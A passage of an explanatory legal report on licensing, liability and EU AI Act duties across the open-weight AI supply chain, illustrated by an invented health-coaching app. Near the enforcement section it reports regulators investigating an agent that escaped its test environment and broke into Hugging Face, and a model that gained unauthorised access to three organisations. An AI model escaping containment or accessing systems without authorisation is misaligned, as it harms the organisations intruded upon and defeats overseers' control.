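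Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division of AI into "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open-source software. The licences of open-weight models vary. Several leading models of 2025 had no use restrictions. DeepSeek-R1 was released under the MIT License, and Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models were released under Apache 2.0. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT License that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Terms can change between versions of the same model. Llama 2's licence prohibited using its outputs to improve other language models, whereas Llama 3.1's allowed this but required the names of the resulting models to begin with "Llama". An integrator therefore has to check the licence of the exact version it downloads.

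### Licence drift

A restriction reaches the integrator only if everyone along the way passes it on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to April 2025. They then searched GitHub for Python code that ran the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and confirmed that 136,375 repositories used 6,999 of them.

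Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository with licences that could be classified, 35.5% violated the study's compatibility rules. In 85% of the violations, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to a repository with the same kind of licence. Violations were less common between datasets and the models trained on them, at 17.5%.

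The 35.5% rate measures mismatched labels, and a court might find far fewer breaches. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules behind the EU's licensing tool, which don't cover restrictions specific to AI, the rate fell to 3.2%. A repository may also contain only code that names a model, which each user downloads from Hugging Face. In that case, the repository's permissive licence covers the code, and its author may never have redistributed the model. The results also depend on whether uploaders entered the right licence. Still, a developer who reads only the repository's licence would not know that the model had restrictions. Most of the mismatches look careless, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of them.

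Restrictions also disappear when developers build one model from another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer and colleagues traced the lineage of models on Hugging Face and found that those descended from Google's Gemma most often switched from the Gemma licence to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of its restrictions. They infer that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

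Suppose the original model in the health-coaching case came with a ban on medical advice, and the volunteer published the fine-tune under the MIT License. The company would have seen only the MIT License. Whether the ban would still apply to the company depends on what kind of right the model developer has.

### Whether a developer can enforce a restriction

If copyright protects the weights, the company needs the developer's permission to copy them, and the volunteer's mistaken label does not count as permission. The developer could then sue the company for infringement even without a contract between them. Licences for ordinary open-source code work this way, and an American appeals court enforced one in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008.

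Henderson and Lemley think weights probably have no copyright under American law, for two reasons. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled programs, which courts protect even though they are also long strings of numbers that people cannot read. A compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the individual weights. The software that runs a model may well have copyright, but users can easily switch to other software.

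Without copyright, the developer must rely on contract. American courts generally enforce terms that users must click to accept, such as those on Meta's official Llama download page. They are much less likely to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. People regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or removed, and someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original ones. In the example, the developer might have a claim against the volunteer for dropping the ban, but probably none against the company that broke it.

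Even a valid contract can fail if it conflicts with federal copyright law. Courts in some parts of the United States reject contract claims that would give a company control over copying where copyright gives it none. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most vulnerable to this challenge. They also doubt that laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection would help the developer, since it has already handed over the whole model.

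The best reply comes from Henderson and Lemley's own analysis of what they call responsible-use terms. A ban on impersonating people or giving unauthorised medical advice protects privacy or safety, so a court could treat it as something other than a disguised copyright claim. A statute can also reinforce a term. California's AI Transparency Act requires some providers to oblige their licensees by contract to keep a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley still urge lawmakers not to rely on untested private terms, and prefer statutes that forbid the harmful uses directly. Their argument concerns American law. Unlike the United States, the EU has a separate right in databases, although it is uncertain whether that right would cover model weights.

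Developers appear to have done little to enforce their licences. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by 2025, despite clear evidence of misuse. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests. It was the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model developer, who sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

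A restriction that no one enforces can still serve as a warning. If the company had clicked to accept a ban on medical advice, it would struggle to claim later that it didn't know the model was unsuitable for a health app. That could help the customer prove negligence and help the developer show that it had taken some care. Meta used its policy this way in 2024, when it told a US government inquiry that the Llama 2 terms prohibit specific high-risk uses. But the warning works only if it reaches the company, and licence drift often removes it.

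### Hosting sites and closed models

Hosting sites have their own terms for people who upload and download. They can remove a file or close an account even if the licence is unenforceable, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. American law gives companies that merely host other people's content broad immunity from civil suits. In *Code as Content*, Cheng (2025) uses GitHub as a case study to argue that lawmakers who regulate user-generated content don't adequately consider how such sites work. For an injured person, the sites' rules on identity may matter more than their rules on content. GitHub records which account made each change, but as Choi notes, it doesn't require accounts to be traceable to real people.

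When a free assistant calls a closed model, the licence on the assistant's code doesn't cover the model. Whoever opens an account with the model's provider accepts the provider's terms for its API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. The account holder is the integrator for a company app and usually the operator for a home installation of OpenClaw. The maintainers and the persona author are not parties to this contract unless they open an account themselves. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of the repositories using such closed services had permissive licences, so a developer can learn little from the repository's licence about what the provider allows.

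Providers' terms can be strict. OpenAI's policy of January 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the user was told about AI's role and limitations. Anthropic's policy of June 2024 also required professional review of advice in high-risk fields. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five providers in November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

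A provider of a closed model can cut off a customer who breaks its terms. When developers built a bot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI suspended their account. But providers don't always build their rules into their models. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even when the terms prohibited such use. In the health-coaching case, a closed model might therefore have given the same advice, putting the company in breach of contract.

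A provider can also use its terms to try to pass a loss on to the customer. The image service Midjourney once told users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". It later removed the clause. Even if valid, such a clause only gives the provider a claim against its customer.

### Whether open release deserves special protection

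A disclaimer doesn't stop an outsider's claim, so contributors who want protection from such claims need it from the law itself. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi traces many people's assumption that this protection already exists to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from claims by people they had injured. Ordinary tort law requires charities to take reasonable care like anyone else, and Choi sees no reason to treat a donated model differently. On this view, liability should not depend on whether a release meets a definition of "open source".

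Choi first developed the argument for software in *Tainted Source Code*, drawing on the law of donated food and blood. American legislatures wanted people to donate, but generally kept donors and organisations liable for either negligence or gross negligence, a serious departure from reasonable care. Choi proposes a similar compromise for open-source contributors, who would be liable for gross negligence or for falling short of professional standards, but not for every ordinary mistake. Hosting sites would have to make contributors easier to trace, and academic publications of code would be exempt. Choi extends the principle to open-weight models.

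The comparison with food and blood is weak because contaminated blood reaches the patient much as the donor gave it, while a fine-tune reaches the user only after others have added a persona, settings and filters. In the invented replays, most of the harmful answers needed several of these together. Ending an immunity doesn't by itself make anyone liable, because the victim must still prove negligence.

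A stronger argument for protecting volunteers than their generosity is that they are badly placed to prevent this kind of harm or pay for it. The work earns them no money for insurance, and they usually can't see who uses it. The company that sells the app knows its customers, can test the finished product and can charge enough to cover its risks. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy similarly opposed placing responsibility on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship in which none of the articles supported making open-source developers liable.

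Liability could also make software less safe by driving away the people who maintain it. About 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects each have a single maintainer, according to a figure Choi quotes. Sharma (2023) points out that nobody wants to pay for a free resource that seems unlimited, although the community that produces it has limits.

Attackers exploited those limits in XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers. Using pseudonymous accounts, they pressed its only maintainer, the unpaid Lasse Collin, to share control, and in February 2024 they used one of the accounts to add a backdoor. Another volunteer, Andres Freund, discovered it before it spread widely. Nobody has identified the attackers, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly have deterred them, but it might have persuaded Collin to give up the project sooner.

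Choi replies that maintainers often know best how their code works and fails, so a rule that covers only the final seller misses people who could have prevented the harm. This argument is more convincing when the component itself is faulty than when the danger arises from one particular use. In the health-coaching case, the volunteer could have discovered that the fine-tune refused less often, but only the company knew that someone taking a blood thinner might rely on it.

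Existing protection for volunteers is narrow. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of individuals who volunteer for non-profit organisations, but not the liability of the organisations themselves. Someone who uploads a fine-tune independently of any organisation would probably not qualify.

The argument for protecting volunteers is also weaker for a company that releases weights as part of its business. Such a company has paid staff, can afford tests and insurance, and may gain customers or influence from the release. Choi's objection to special treatment applies most strongly to these companies.

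For volunteers, the disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because a gross negligence standard would already spare most people who made an honest mistake from liability. Immunity can also end a case early, whereas a volunteer relying on a lenient standard of care may have to pay for a long defence before winning. As an example of what litigation can cost even a company, Jewitt and colleagues cite Ross Intelligence, which shut down during a copyright suit, long before the final judgment. But full immunity would also protect a fine-tuner who knew that a model gave dangerous medical advice and still recommended it for health apps.

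## Duties of model developers and fine-tuners under the EU AI Act

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties to regulators under the EU AI Act since August 2025. A licence can settle some claims between people who share a model, but it can't release any of them from these duties. The developer of the original model is usually a provider, but a fine-tuner hardly ever becomes one, even when the fine-tune makes the model much more dangerous.

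### Which models and people the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many systems. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rough test based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

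operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter (a model weight) for each token (a word or part of a word). About two are for processing the token, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, seven times the threshold. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

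The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the compute threshold, while one with 600 million exceeds it because it trained on about 11 times as many tokens. The test therefore allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute went into it, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it falls below the threshold.

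The provider is whoever develops such a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. This applies even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. If a developer uploads weights to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. However, the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so hobbyists have some reason to think the duties don't apply to them. The guidelines don't discuss hobbyists, but when the Commission set the compute threshold, it disregarded models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

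A developer outside the EU can also avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider as well. It would have to document a model it didn't train, so integrators should check for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

### What a provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for model developers, and Article 54 adds a fifth for those outside the EU. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, left Article 53 unchanged.

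| Duty | Who it serves | Does a qualifying open-source release escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model and the results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Give integrators information about the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Authorities | Yes |
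| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Copyright holders | No |
| Publish a summary of the training data | The public | No |

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are those that are specific to the most capable models and could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out the duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

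These duties last for the model's whole life. Some are harder for an open-weight developer than for the owner of a hosted service, because the developer can't see how people use downloaded copies. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission won't accept the argument that existing safeguards have removed the risk, although those safeguards can help the developer meet its duties under Article 55.

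### When open-source developers are exempt

A developer who qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to meet the first three duties in the table. The Act's reasoning is that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Publication reveals little about the training data, however, so the two duties about data still apply.

Three conditions apply. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model. The developer must not charge for any of this.

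The European Commission interprets the licence condition less strictly than the Open Source Initiative does. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet it easily. A licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups, and it may require people who share the model to keep the same terms. An OpenRAIL licence that bans medical advice could therefore qualify, although the developer would have to justify each forbidden use.

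A licence does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids sharing, or requires another licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence appears not to qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for separate permission. Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify, because its special condition for very large products is only that they display the model's name, and the Commission generally accepts requirements to give credit.

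The Commission's idea of charging money is broader than a price for the download. The exemption is unavailable if the developer:

- lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses
- makes users buy support or maintenance in order to get access
- offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there
- requires users' personal data, unless it uses the data solely for the model's security and gains nothing commercially

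A developer may still sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as the open model remains free and fully usable. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as charging either.

Even a fully free release loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk, and size can be enough to put it in that category. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, as many as the largest Llama 3.1 has, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. The developer would then have all the duties in the table as well as those in Article 55. The operation count can also understate a model's capabilities, because a developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one needn't include the compute used to train the larger one.

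The exemption matters to integrators because the second duty exists for their benefit. A small company that builds on a closed model is entitled to information that gives it a good understanding of the model's limitations. If it builds on an exempt open model, it has only what the developer publishes. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must describe at least the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of building it into a system. The documentation of tests and their results is the part most likely to reveal how readily a model gives medical advice, but it goes to the authorities, and an exempt developer doesn't have to prepare it.

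### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

The Act anticipates that people will modify models but doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If so, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the original developer may still have duties.

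Suppose the volunteer in the health-coaching case started from the 8-billion-parameter model and trained all its weights on 100 million tokens (very roughly 75 million words).

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The volunteer's fine-tune | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

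The threshold is 50,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so whether a fine-tune reaches the threshold depends on how much text the fine-tuner used. The volunteer would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. On the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, a single chip would complete the actual fine-tune in less than three hours but would need about 15 years to reach the threshold.

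Fine-tuners often don't know how much compute the original training took. If they can't estimate it either, they use a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The second figure, 3.3 × 10²², is lower than the threshold in the table, but the volunteer's fine-tune would still need almost 7,000 times as much compute to reach it.

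Someone can therefore weaken a model's refusals with a short fine-tune, as Qi and colleagues did in their experiments, without taking on any of a provider's duties. The volunteer's work doesn't give the original developer any new duties either. The developer's model is well below the threshold for systemic risk, so Article 55 doesn't require the developer to consider what fine-tuners might do. Under the rules for models, nobody has a duty to check whether the fine-tuned version gives dangerous medical advice. Any such duty would have to come from the separate rules for complete AI systems.

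### Arguments over the threshold

The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the model has systemic risk, its original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a change will alter that risk, so the modifier is better placed to assess it. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tune takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would have applied sooner to people who modify large models than to people who make the same change to small ones.

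These are good reasons to impose duties above the threshold, but they don't show that smaller changes are harmless. Compute measures the amount of training, but the danger depends largely on what the model learned. Gradual changes can also stay below the threshold, since ten fine-tuners could each build on the previous one's version without any of them coming near a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. It describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking and says it may revise the threshold as fine-tuners use more compute.

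Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect, at least for models without systemic risk. A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new data. If the fine-tuner releases the model as open source, the documentation duty does not apply. In the health-coaching case, the volunteer would have had to publish a summary of the training data, which might have alerted a careful integrator, but would not have had to test the model's refusals.

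More is at stake when the original model has systemic risk, because its modifier would take on all the duties in Article 55, which few volunteers could meet. Those duties could instead apply to anyone whose fine-tune measurably weakens a model's safeguards. That would fit the danger better, but fine-tuners would have to run safety tests, rather than just count tokens, to find out whether the rules applied to them.

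The one-third figure is only an indication, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. Someone who removed the safeguards from a model with systemic risk using little compute might therefore still count as its provider, on the ground that the change significantly affected systemic risk. The argument is weaker for smaller models, since a model that refuses less often hasn't obviously become more general or more capable. The guidelines also don't apply to EU liability law, so staying below the threshold is no defence against an injured person's claim.

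### The Code of Practice and what it offers integrators

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce fines for those that have. Other providers must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information. In July 2025, PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta, then one of the best-known open-weight developers, would not sign.

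The GPAI Code of Practice deals with responsibility mainly inside the company that makes a model. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to decide who on its staff oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff and computing power. This could help an investigator find the right person to question at a large developer, but it doesn't divide responsibility between that developer and the fine-tuners and integrators who use its model.

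An integrator also can't infer much about a small open model's safety from its developer's signature, because an exempt developer only has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary, unless it volunteers for the commitments on systemic risk, as the Act allows.

Integrators have a right to complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office opened a channel for companies that think a provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. A separate tool lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach. The customer who had the stroke could use this tool, but she could not recover her loss through it.

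### Enforcement as of December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). These models include many open ones that people still fine-tune, such as Llama 3.1. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

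In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall wouldn't reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded, but the AI Office can download and test an open-weight model without asking the developer for access.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that some recipients had only smaller models. According to a Chinese-language legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, and the Commission hasn't published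 the full list.

The only investigations reported in any detail concern OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is looking into an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it excludes models still in research or testing. A developer that has released a model's weights to the public could hardly make that argument about the released version.

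By early December 2026 there was no public report of the AI Office taking action over an open-weight model or against a fine-tuner. Most recipients of its requests are unknown, so some may be open-weight developers. A case against a volunteer fine-tuner is unlikely under the current guidelines, because the AI Office would first have to show that the volunteer was a provider.

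## When an integrator takes on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems separately from models. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds an interface and whatever else people need to use it, so whoever offers the finished assistant can have duties that the fine-tuner of its model does not. These duties depend heavily on the assistant's purpose. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants will have to meet a long list of requirements, but one offering a health coach may have to do little more than tell people they are talking to a machine.

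### Providers, deployers and people at home

As with models, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Putting the system into service under their own name also makes them the provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers the public a chatbot under its own brand is a provider, and so is a public authority that builds one for its own use.

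A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. According to the guidelines, this means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. If a gym bought the health-coaching app to advise its members, the gym would be a deployer. A trainer who used the app on the gym's instructions would not be a separate deployer.

| Person in the health-coaching case | Likely role under the rules for AI systems | Reason |
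|---|---|---|
| Model developer | None, though it has duties under the rules for models | Released weights without a usable system |
| Volunteer fine-tuner | None | Also released only weights |
| Framework maintainers | Probably none | Published a component |
| Persona author | None | Published text |
| Small company | Provider | Combined the parts and sold the app under its own name |
| Customer | None | Used the app for personal purposes |

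The maintainers' position is the least certain. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the current definitions leave a system's boundaries unclear when someone combines several components, and therefore leave it unclear who has a provider's duties. OpenClaw is a hard case. Its maintainers can call it a component because it contains no model, but it supplies nearly everything else.

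A private individual who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as running an OpenClaw agent to plan a holiday, has no duties as a deployer. The Commission reads this exemption broadly, since its examples include a person who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media. But anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so a freelancer whose OpenClaw agent answers clients' emails is a deployer.

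The personal exemption covers only the duties of deployers, not those of providers. A regulator is still unlikely to treat someone who assembles an assistant at home from free parts as a provider, although they have arguably developed a system and put it into service for their own use. A person who runs a program on a laptop hardly does so "under their own name or trademark", and the Commission's examples of in-house providers are organisations. The case for treating the person as a provider becomes much stronger once they sell access to the assistant.

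### The exemption for open-source systems

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that exempt open-source work from parts of the Act. The broadest is Article 2(12), which takes AI systems with a free and open-source licence out of the Act altogether. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, it has three exceptions:

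- high-risk systems
- systems that fall under Article 5, which prohibits certain practices such as harmful manipulation
- systems that fall under Article 50, which requires providers and deployers to be open about the use of AI

The Act's open-source exemption does little for assistants, because it doesn't extend to Article 50, which covers systems that talk to people or generate text. A free spam filter remains exempt, but the Act would have required little of its provider anyway. The Commission's guidelines confirm that providers of open-source chatbots must comply with Article 50. People who publish free components that are not AI systems don't have to comply, although the Commission encourages them to include features that help others comply.

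The exemption in Article 2(12) also covers only systems released under a free licence. The health-coaching company built its app from free parts but sold the app as a proprietary product, so it couldn't use the exemption even if Article 50 didn't exist.

### High-risk systems and their intended purpose

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Its purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document the system, make human oversight possible, and make it suitably accurate and robust. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these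 requirements.

The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would make it difficult for a provider to avoid the high-risk rules by adding a sentence to its terms of service. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats the system as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer also doesn't help if the provider's examples or advertising promote the disclaimed use.

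In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) welcome the draft because it was previously unclear whether authorities could consider how people actually use an agent, and not only how its provider describes it. But the draft could apply to free assistants as well as commercial ones. If a project advertises an assistant for any task, the assistant might count as high-risk and lose the open-source exemption, even if the project never mentions recruitment or law enforcement. The maintainers could reduce that risk by stating the same limits everywhere they describe the software.

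### Three ways to become the provider of someone else's system

An integrator who builds an app from components is its provider from the start. Article 25 deals with people who begin with a complete system that someone else has already put on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

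- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares this definition with the EU's machinery rules, under which a change is substantial if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.

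Daniel Schnurr wrote *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. The paper applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that has bought a tool for screening job applicants. The retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it also starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings. It is less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu counts, since this changes no code but can change who gets an interview. The answer depends partly on how many future changes the vendor anticipated in its first assessment, so a vendor that describes them broadly can spare itself and its customers later assessments.

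Small changes can also accumulate, as they can under the one-third rule for fine-tuners. Schnurr suggests that authorities could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges this would raise compliance costs.

### What the first provider must hand over

When a third party takes over as provider, the first provider is no longer responsible under the Act for that specific system. It must still help its successor. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, made this duty more concrete. Where relevant, the first provider has to supply:

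- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The second item, a list of known failures, may be the most valuable to an integrator. A company could learn from it that an assistant gives confident answers about medicines, and might otherwise find this out only when a customer is injured. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the amended duty a partial solution because some risks arise only when an agent runs with particular tools in a particular setting, and the company that built the original system can't anticipate all of them.

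The first provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't settle where this statement must appear or whether the provider also needs technical barriers. A notice in the documentation would suit an open-source project better than a licence condition, because a licence that bans particular uses would conflict with the Open Source Definition.

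An integrator who ignores such a notice still becomes the provider, but has to assess and document the system without the original provider's help. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell its original provider, so the original provider may never find out. A small company should look for such a notice before it builds a high-risk product on someone else's assistant.

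### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except when they supply general-purpose AI models.

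If the health-coaching app were high-risk, the maintainers of the free framework would not need an agreement with the company. The model developer would, even though it gave the weights away and may never have heard of the app. On a literal reading, the volunteer would need one too, because the fine-tune is still a general-purpose model and Article 25(4) applies to the third party that supplies a model, whether or not that person counts as the model's provider. Requiring this of someone who has no duties under the rules for models would be odd, and a court might well interpret the text more narrowly. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could resolve the question.

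The AI Office may publish model contract terms for these agreements, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reports that the Office had not yet done so. The paper recommends that suppliers state whether their model is suitable for high-risk use, and under what conditions. For downloaded weights, such a public statement is more realistic than thousands of separate contracts, though it isn't clear whether it would count as a written agreement.

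A company can opt out of the duty to help a successor, but not of the duty to make a supplier's agreement. Schnurr therefore thinks a company that has ruled out high-risk uses of its assistant might still have to help an integrator who builds it into a high-risk product.

### Turning a general assistant into a recruiter

A prompt can be enough to make someone the provider of a high-risk system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant that is not high-risk and writes a prompt template for it. The company's tool sends the assistant the template, a job description and a batch of CVs, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the assistant has not changed, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a new purpose listed in Annex III.

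*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some deployers will adapt systems with prompts instead of fine-tuning so that they can deny having made a substantial modification. This argument is weak even for a system that is already high-risk, because the definition concerns a change's effect on compliance and purpose rather than the technique used. Schnurr says that system prompts that unlock new capabilities may count as substantial modifications. The argument fails in the recruiter example, because the company's duties come from the new purpose and don't depend on a substantial modification.

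Schnurr finds it less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its employees a general assistant and the personnel department uses it. Staff there may still rank applicants themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or, in some cases, compare candidates' skills. The Act allows a provider to classify a system as not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, although an authority can disagree. If such everyday use were enough to change a system's purpose, a great many employers would become providers, which Schnurr considers out of proportion to the risk. A saved prompt that tells the assistant to rank applicants would be much stronger evidence of a new purpose than a few questions from individual employees.

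An agent's classification can depend as much on the data it can access as on its prompt. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The article advises teams to reconsider an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data, tools or the people it affects.

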